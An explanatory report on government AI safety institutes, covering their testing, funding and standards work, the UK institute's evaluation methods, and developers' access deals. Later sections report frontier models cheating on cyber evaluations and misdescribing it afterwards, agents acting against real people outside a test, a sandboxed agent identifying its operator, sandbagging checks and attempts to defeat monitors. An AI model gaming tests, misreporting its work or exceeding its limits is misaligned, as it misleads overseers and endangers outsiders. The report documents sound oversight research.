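# Testing, research funding and standards-setting as core functions of state AI safety bodies

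## What state AI safety bodies are and the three jobs they do

A state AI safety body is an institute or centre that a government sets up to understand and reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain founded the first in 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France and others followed within about two years. Most of these bodies employ technical specialists and have no power to regulate companies. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, a regulator that took on some of the same work. The three main jobs of these bodies are testing AI models, funding outside researchers, and writing methods and standards that other people use.

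### From a British taskforce to an international network

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. A foundation model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of data and can do many different tasks; ChatGPT runs on one. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* lists the aims as safety, "sovereign" national capability and wide use of AI across the economy, with pilots in public services planned within six months. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

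The safety work split off that November, when Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the taskforce's safety research and model evaluations went to a new AI Safety Institute, while the science and technology department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building national capability. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved it to the centre of government in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

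The United States announced an institute in the same month as Britain and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the three together because the events leading up to Bletchley shaped them all.

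Canada set money aside for an institute in April 2024. South Korea and Singapore introduced theirs at a second summit, in Seoul that May, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*; Singapore renamed an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. Governments at Seoul also agreed to link their institutes in a network. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with experts from nine countries and the European Union, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The later institutes are less well documented. An unsigned briefing, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, dates the founding of the Canadian and Korean institutes to November 2024, the French body and India's announcement to January 2025, and Australia's institute to November 2025.

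The abbreviations are confusing. "AISI" at first meant the British, the American or the Japanese institute. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, an abbreviation the Canadian AI Safety Institute already used. The American body had become CAISSI by autumn 2026, but documents from the months between use "CAISI" for both, and readers can tell which one the writer means only from a nearby mention of NIST or Canada. The terms "the American centre" and "the Canadian institute" avoid this ambiguity.

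### What goes in and what comes out

To test a particular model, the government body needs access to it, staff who can design and run tests, and computing power to run them on. The tests produce a finding about that model, such as how much it would help someone planning a cyber-attack.

Such a test is usually called an evaluation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early evaluations. The first was abilities that a criminal or attacker could misuse, such as in cyber-crime, biology or chemistry. The others were effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Ministers wanted government staff to run evaluations because companies ran most of the existing ones on their own models, and nobody outside could verify the results.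 Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge that companies and universities do not hold. Under the same document, the institute would not declare any system safe and would have no say over whether a company released one.

The models in question are mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The governments at Bletchley defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Developers keep many frontier models closed and let customers use them only through the developer's own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it. A testing body therefore needs the company's permission to start testing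 a closed model, but not an open-weight one. The gap in capability between the two has been shrinking, at least on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on these tasks as closed frontier models that were four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Funding research does not require access to a model. A government body invites proposals, chooses among them and pays grants to outside researchers. The body can be small, since it needs reviewers and administrators more than engineers. But it gives up some control, because grant-holders choose much of what they study. Results may take years and may not concern any particular model. Even if the research proves to be of little value, the country gains people who learned the field by doing it.

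A standard is an agreed and published way of doing or measuring something. A voluntary standard is binding only if a law, contract or buyer adopts it. To develop standards, researchers check whether a test gives the same answer when different people run it, and whether it measures what its users think it measures. Safety bodies also consult the companies and specialists who would have to use the result. This work produces methods for others to apply, such as a guide to testing, a template for describing a model, or a draft for a standards committee. NIST's consortium of outside organisations works in this way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a group of members who develop "zero drafts", early texts for the private-sector process that produces formal standards.

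Assurance is the applied end of the same work. It covers the testing, auditing and certification that give a buyer or the public grounds to trust an AI system. Some governments publish software and checklists for this purpose, and a company that runs them on its own product is applying the government's method. The company's tests may look just like the ones British officials run, but the officials' results go to the government. The company's results go to the company and perhaps its customers, and the government may never see them.

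Some products fit two headings. The British institute wrote a program called Inspect to run its own evaluations and then released it for anyone to use, so it now also serves as assurance tooling. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that such software survives changes to the institution that made it, but that running the tests gives outsiders no authority to act on the results.

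### Two published classifications

The best-known classification of this work comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, where Araujo and colleagues studied the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in August 2024. They name three core functions. Research means advancing the science of AI safety through an institute's own studies and through grants and partnerships. Standards means guidelines and protocols that influence what companies and governments do. Cooperation means connecting governments, industry and society. They treat evaluations as the central activity that all three functions draw on, rather than as a fourth function.

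In July 2024, Alexandre Variengien and Charles Martinet gave another version of the three jobs in *AI Safety Institutes*, published on the OECD's AI policy site: evaluating AI systems, conducting foundational research and facilitating information exchange. The views are their own and not necessarily the OECD's. Their list follows, almost item for item, the three functions that the British government had given its institute eight months earlier, so as a general scheme it draws heavily on one country's plan.

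Sorting by inputs and outputs cuts across both lists:

| Activity | Araujo and colleagues | Variengien and Martinet | By inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials test an unreleased model | Evaluations, across all functions | Evaluating systems | Testing |
| A grant to a university group | Research | Foundational research | Funding |
| A published guide to testing | Standards | No function of its own | Standards work |
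| Officials study a new safeguard | Research | Foundational research | Depends on the product |
| Institutes exchange results | Cooperation | Information exchange | No function of its own |

The main difference is in the second row. Both published lists put grants and in-house studies under "research", so a body with a hundred engineers and a body with a grants office can fall into the same category. This mattered little for Araujo and colleagues, who wanted to describe what three similar institutes had in common, but it hides most of the difference between the British and Canadian bodies. Cooperation is left out because institutes have to produce findings, research or methods before they have anything to exchange.

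The fourth row shows a weakness in this scheme. An in-house study counts as testing if it yields a better test, and as standards work if it yields a method for others to use. Some basic research by government staff does neither, so it fits none of the three headings well.

### How to tell which function is the core one

A core function is the work that takes most of a body's money and staff and yields most of its output. Official mandates are a poor guide to it, because nearly all of them cover everything. In an account of one year's work, Britain's AI Security Institute listed all three functions: assessing the safety of models, galvanising the research field and developing global standards. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised in September 2026, covers research and development, testing, standards and the application of best practices. Mandates can also change without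 the work changing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the AI Security Institute's mandate in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. The institute's published output still consists largely of evaluation reports and testing software.

Checklists have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which scores countries, checks separately whether each has a national research body, dedicated research funding and joint evaluations. A government can meet all three criteria while spending nine-tenths of its money on one of them.

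Three kinds of evidence are more useful, though each has its own bias. Budget lines, where a government publishes them, show what it was willing to pay for. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* compared the institutes in 2024 but could not establish Japan's funding or how much of Singapore's start-up grant remained. Staffing shows what work a body can do itself. In February 2024 the British AI Safety Institute was advertising for a head of engineering, a senior research scientist and team leaders for cyber and safeguards work, the kind of staff a body hires to run tests. Published output shows what a body has produced, but it leaves out anything secret, and testers keep more of their work secret than grant-makers do.

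Headcount alone also understates how much a funding body does. A few administrators can hand out millions in grants, while a testing team with the same budget would employ many engineers.

The American centre's visible output is mainly that of a testing body, although its original purpose and its 2025 name both refer to standards. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* quotes that purpose as to "facilitate the development of standards for safety, security, and testing of AI models". *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The centre also has a standards project on AI agents. NIST created a consortium alongside the centre to work on measurement standards, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for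 members* noted that the agency had shared no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium may have done work that was not made public.

Canada is the opposite case. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed "evaluations" as the Canadian institute's activity, based on a partnership agreement with Britain, and noted that Canada had published no updates on the institute itself. That was a fair reading of the plans, but once the institute was running, it mainly funded outside researchers, so the entry is now misleading.

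Even with good evidence, it is hard to decide what counts as part of a body. CFG lists Singapore's Digital Trust Centre together with the government's media and technology regulator and a separate foundation, AI Verify. In the United States, parts of NIST outside the centre do much of the standards work. Counting only the named institute's budget would leave out much of the work on methods and tools in both countries.

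## How a government team tests a frontier model

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute do most of the work of an evaluation before the developer gives them access to the model. They choose a risk, write the tasks, decide how to score them and draft the report. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published in October 2024, is the fullest public account of this process. Later posts add detail, mostly on how to run AI agents and how to check what they did.

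### Choosing a risk and building the tasks

An evaluation starts from a question, such as whether a model would help an inexperienced person carry out a cyber-attack. The institute prefers questions where the possible harm is large, government has its own expertise and nobody else is doing the work. Staff then build a risk model, an account of how the model's capabilities could lead to real-world harm. It covers who the attacker might be, what stops that person today and which of those barriers the AI could remove.

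The risk model determines many details of the tasks. If the worry is a novice attacker, the prompts should read like a novice's, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. Staff also need several kinds of task, because they found that a model's scores varied greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a low score in one area does not rule out dangerous ability in the others.

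Testing directly whether a model can help cause mass harm would be dangerous, so staff substitute a safer task that requires similar skills and ask specialists whether success at it predicts success at the dangerous one. The value of the test depends heavily on that judgement, which outsiders can rarely check because detailed risk models often contain sensitive information about particular threats.

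The institute described four kinds of test in 2024:

- **Automated question sets.** The model answers questions in a field such as chemistry. A second language model marks the answers against a rubric that specialists wrote, and staff compare its marks with human ones.
- **Agent tasks.** The model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps without help. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters, the flag, somewhere in a target computer system.
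- **Expert red teaming.** Specialists probe the model by hand. This goes deeper than an automated test but covers less, and the specialists usually try each scenario only once.
- **Human uplift studies.** Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

Testing starts with the quickest step, a round of automated tests, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results show a worrying rise in capability, staff spend another week or two on manual work and some red teaming. A large jump leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. The weakness of this approach is that if the automated tests miss something, nothing triggers the slower ones. The institute listed this problem as an open scientific question.

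Staff write down the background, methods, baselines, scoring rules and expected form of the results in advance, because a company may be days from releasing the model. They call this preregistration, after the practice in medical and psychological research. It saves time and makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the scores. The plan leaves out the final prompts because staff must tune them to the model.

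### Running the model

The UK AI Security Institute writes its tests in Inspect, its own open-source software. An evaluation has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The software's documentation, *Inspect*, illustrates them with a psychological test of whether someone can follow what other people believe. Each row of the dataset holds a short story about a moved object, a question about it and the correct answer. The solver asks the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. The scorer uses another language model to compare the result with the correct answer.

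A cyber task has the same three parts. The dataset entry describes a target system that contains a flag, which is a specific string, and the scorer only checks whether the model found it. The solver is a more complicated program called an agent scaffold. It runs a command the model proposes, returns the output and prompts the model for the next command, perhaps hundreds of times.

Those commands run inside a sandbox, a computing environment that staff have cut off from other systems. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the commands in. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), staff set the level of isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the host machine and network access.

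Before the scored runs, staff try to bring out the most a model can do, a step called elicitation. They try different prompts, add tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Tuning prompts on the scored tasks makes a model look more capable than it is, so staff use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

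Staff then run each task several times, because a language model can approach it differently each time. They also need scores from other models or people for comparison. Inspect has a mode in which a human expert attempts the same task in the same environment, so staff can time the attempt.

The headline figure is usually the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. To learn why the other attempts failed, staff read the transcripts, the complete records of the model's messages, commands and results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, or ten attempts per model per task. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several gave up early on hard tasks, and two used their tools on fewer than half their turns, although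 they were instructed to use them every turn. Anyone who looked only at pass rates would have mistaken all of this for inability. When staff find many refusals, they can try other prompts, and when they find a broken tool, they can repair the test environment.

Test results depend partly on chance, both in which tasks are included and in how the model behaves on each run. For one set of cyber results, the institute randomly resampled both tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time. The spread of these results shows how much the estimate depends on chance.

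Finally, staff complete the draft report and send the findings to the developer, before the model's release if possible. The public may get a short post or a long technical document. The report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) presents UK AISI's cyber results under four headings, from finding vulnerabilities to planning attacks, and lists ways to extend those tests. The biology section describes its methods and datasets.

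### Why the toolkit counts as an output

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code by June 2026, two years after the institute released it, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial, citing features that would have taken it months to build. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Other governments use it too, and the institute helped the American centre adopt the sandboxing tools.

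Shared testing software is a product in its own right because its value does not depend on any one model. A finding about a model from April 2026 is mainly of historical interest a year later, but a team testing next year's model can start from the same code. Shared software also makes it easier to repeat another team's test and find out why the results differ. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* reported that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute at the time of the launch, gave a similar reason, saying that testers need a shared approach if they want to collaborate.

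Some of the work has since moved out of government. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection of ready-made tests, according to its *Inspect Evals*. The playbook from June 2026 describes the infrastructure around the software, such as how to isolate a test, record calls to model providers and host very large open-weight models. Wide use of the toolkit does not show that the tests people write with it are good, and an error in shared code can affect many organisations' results at once.

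### A worked example: "The Last Ones"

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, but a real attack on a company requires many skills, used in order across several machines. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, the institute builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

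Dividing the attack into steps lets staff measure partial progress. If they had recorded only complete attacks, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero, and nobody could have told whether models were getting closer to finishing. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and scores were still rising at that limit.

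Most of the gap in average steps between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven runs therefore averaged around 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6.

A month later, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The developers of both models have released newer ones since.

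Ten attempts is a small number, and a confidence interval shows how small. The textbook formula works badly here; for a model with no successes in ten it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were certain for ever. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p as the share of successes, n as the number of runs and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

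For 3 successes in 10 this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or 11% to 60%.

| Model | Reported | Complete runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same chance of finishing, a gap of three or more successes would still turn up in about 37% of comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). To reliably tell a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, the institute would need around 40 runs of each version. The completion counts are therefore not enough to rank the newer checkpoint above the older one or above GPT-5.5. The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment,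 provides better evidence that the newer checkpoint improved. The older checkpoint never finished it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

One valid complete run is enough to show that a model can finish an attack of this length without human help, and three make a fluke less likely. An attacker may also be able to try again. Even if the chance of success per attempt is only 11%, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

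That last calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true on the range but not at most companies. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. More runs would narrow the interval for this one simulated network without showing how the model would perform on others, so the institute is building ranges with defences.

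### How a score can mislead

Weak elicitation is the oldest worry, and the UK AI Security Institute has never claimed to have solved it. In 2024 it wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would. Its checklist of good practice makes elicitation more consistent. But no test can show that a better prompt does not exist, so a high score is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that the model lacks it.

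A model may also notice that it is being tested. This matters if it then behaves differently, particularly if it does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an exercise from April 2026 in which staff put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The exercise showed that agents can find clues to their situation, but not that they lower their scores in response. The institute also tried out ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another team looks for it.

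Cheating inflates scores. The UK AI Security Institute defines it as taking a shortcut to a task's goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by its rules, and does not use the word to imply intent. In July 2026 the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat across its cyber capability evaluations. Some searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked a machine that was not the target or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute takes this to mean that how a company trains its model matters as well as the model's ability.

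To detect cheating, staff relied on a monitor, a second language model that reads the full record of each attempt and flags suspicious steps. Asking the tested models afterwards did not work well, because they did not reliably report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better, since it often left out the cheating. Staff tested the monitor on cheating they had already found by hand, and it missed some, so the published rates are minimums.

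Staff also review the transcripts behind published capability results by hand, and the institute believes that no successful cheating has inflated those results. This check is sensible but limited, because a shortcut that both the monitor and the human reader missed would look like a legitimate success. The American centre, then called CAISI, ran into the same problem and built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* returned to this method as a way to find and fix such cases.

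A week after the cheating report came out, the institute discovered a more serious failure. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed. Staff could not say for certain whether the agents mistook the outside world for part of the exercise, so the behaviour could reflect either recklessness about real people or a failure to see that they were real.

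The institute responded by changing its tests. It now requires a reason for allowing internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also adding monitors that can stop a run. In September it published a further evaluation, in which it tested for similar behaviour in simulation and found it more often in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in the company's earlier models.

### The capacity that testing builds

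Much of the skill in this work is hard to write down, and a government loses it when experienced staff leave. Someone who has read hundreds of transcripts can recognise a broken tool or a model that has stopped attempting the task, and would be slower to accept a surprising score. The UK AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and set up a working group so that staff could share what they learned, including what had failed.

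Repeated testing also produces a record across companies. Each developer knows its own models best, but the institute can give the same tasks to all of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, was the first public analysis of that record. It covers more than 30 models and two years of tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. The institute's report also found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Progress on the hardest cyber tasks was faster still. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks.

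The UK AI Security Institute also tracks how long a task models can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The institute described the calculation's weaknesses in detail. Staff had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used specialists' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. However, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model was left out.

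Staff who have run such tests can judge what a company claims about its own model. If a developer announces that its model failed a test for a dangerous capability, these staff know to ask how many attempts it had, what tools and token budget it was given, whether it refused or was unable, and who read the transcripts. Officials who have never run such a test would struggle to know which answers matter.

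### Could private evaluators do it instead?

Private organisations already do much of this testing. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. Using METR's data, the UK AI Security Institute calculated that this length doubles every 4.2 months, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. METR and Apollo Research use the same toolkit as the government, and the institute asked METR for an independent review of its July incident. A range like "The Last Ones" does not seem to require state secrets either, since the institute has described its design in a public paper. A government could presumably pay such groups for their results instead of hiring its own engineers.

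The usual argument for government testing, which the British government made in 2023, is that some tests need secret knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute adds that good risk models often need highly sensitive details about threats and the people behind them. Evaluators have to know which steps in making a weapon are hard before they can test whether a model makes those steps easier. Governments share classified material only with people who hold a security clearance, which most staff at private evaluators lack.

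Access to secret knowledge is a good argument for governments to run tests involving chemical and biological weapons, and cyber tests based on what a particular hostile group can do. It is a much weaker argument for tests on a simulated corporate network. It also shows less than its supporters may want, since governments already give security clearances to defence contractors' employees and could do the same for a testing firm. Outsiders cannot measure how much the secret knowledge improves the tests, because the results that depend on it most are the least likely to be published.

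A more practical reason to keep at least some testers in government is that a ministry that bought all its evaluations would still have to decide which tests to order, whether to believe the results, and what to do when two evaluators disagreed. The UK AI Security Institute noted that cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a buyer with no experience reading transcripts might not have understood what had gone wrong. This is a case for a team that runs enough tests to stay competent, and that team could be much smaller than Britain's.

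## Government testers' dependence on developers for model access

The developer of a closed model decides whether government staff can test it before release, which version they see and how long they have. No British or American law compels a developer to agree, so both countries have relied on voluntary arrangements since 2023. Government staff can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement once its weights are public.

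### What each level of access allows

Staff with an ordinary customer account can test a model only after its release and with its safeguards in place. Those safeguards can make it harder to measure the model's capabilities, as the British institute found in its transcript study. An early interface works similarly but opens before release, when the developer can still fix any problems staff find.

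Developers can also supply a version of a model with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. Government testers use it to measure what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards. They still need the ordinary version to learn how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text helps government testers look for cheating or deliberate underperformance by the model, although it does not reveal every case.

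Government testers who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines, retrain it, study its internal activity and keep their prompts private. If they can only use the model through an interface, every prompt passes through the developer's servers, so they can't include secret material unless the developer sets the model up in a classified environment.

| Level of access | What staff can do | British institute | American centre |
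|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test the product that customers get | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| Early interface | Find problems before release | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced safeguards | Measure ability without refusals | Yes | Yes, frequently |
| Visible reasoning | Look for cheating or underperformance | Yes, for some models | Yes, for open-weight models at least |
| Weights | Run, retrain and look inside the model | Open-weight models | Open-weight models |
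| Classified setting | Use secret material in tests | Unclear from public documents | Agreements allow it |

The American entries rely largely on NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026. Britain's AISI says it has pre-deployment access to leading models and "privileged access" to how companies develop them. Neither account mentions the weights of closed models. AISI's work also extends beyond models to the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, and in July 2026 it reported on attempts to defeat them.

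### The voluntary agreements

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to its list of updates. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

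In August 2024 the American centre reached its own first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn and winter the two governments jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1.

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier deals to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but it counted only five and left out Meta. On the same day, the British institute announced a partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

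The American arrangement had a weak legal basis because developers had volunteered and the centre had no permanent standing in law. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed by then.

### What developers gain and what they can withhold

Developers get free testing from people who know things their own staff do not. Microsoft tests its own models regularly, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the American centre adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Fixing a weakness before release is also cheaper than fixing it after an attacker finds it. Cooperation probably also makes it harder for legislators to argue for compulsory testing.

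In return, the developer gives up little control. It can refuse to share a model, supply it a few days before launch, or keep back the version without safeguards. The best-documented refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

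The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. Mint, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was hard to reconcile with the 2024 agreement to share access. The institute had not lost all access, since de Zoete said that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

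The dispute eased on 12 October, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by the United States, which Narayan credited partly to a recent summit with King Charles III. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reported.

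Britain therefore needs consent from the developer and, in practice, from the developer's government. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes the same problem earlier in 2026, when the Trump administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The British institute did get access to Mythos 5 at some point, since it later published an analysis of the model's behaviour during its July incident.

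### The American order of June 2026 and the attempt to make access compulsory

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, access works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
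2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen their defences.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or permission for new models. The 30-day period comes before a model's release to the partners, so the public release may come considerably later. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By the British institute's timings, 30 days is enough for automated tests and a first round of manual work, but a human uplift study alone could take most of that time.

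The order does not name the American centre. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the framework, and they must consult several parties, including the Commerce Department through NIST. The centre, which had spent two years building relationships with developers, therefore had only an advisory role in setting the new rules for access.

Officials had finalised the framework by 3 August but did not say what was in it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain.

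Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". There is evidence that the government can hold back a release without a licensing law. In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). But that happened before the framework was finished, so it is better evidence of the administration's general influence over companies than of the framework's effect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could also use their say over trusted partners against companies they dislike.

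Two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to replace the voluntary system with a legal duty. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial changes, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

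That last provision protects companies if the agency takes too long, so the duty is only as strong as the government's ability to test quickly. By 17 November the bill had gone no further than two House committees. Even if it passed, it would not give British testers a right of access.

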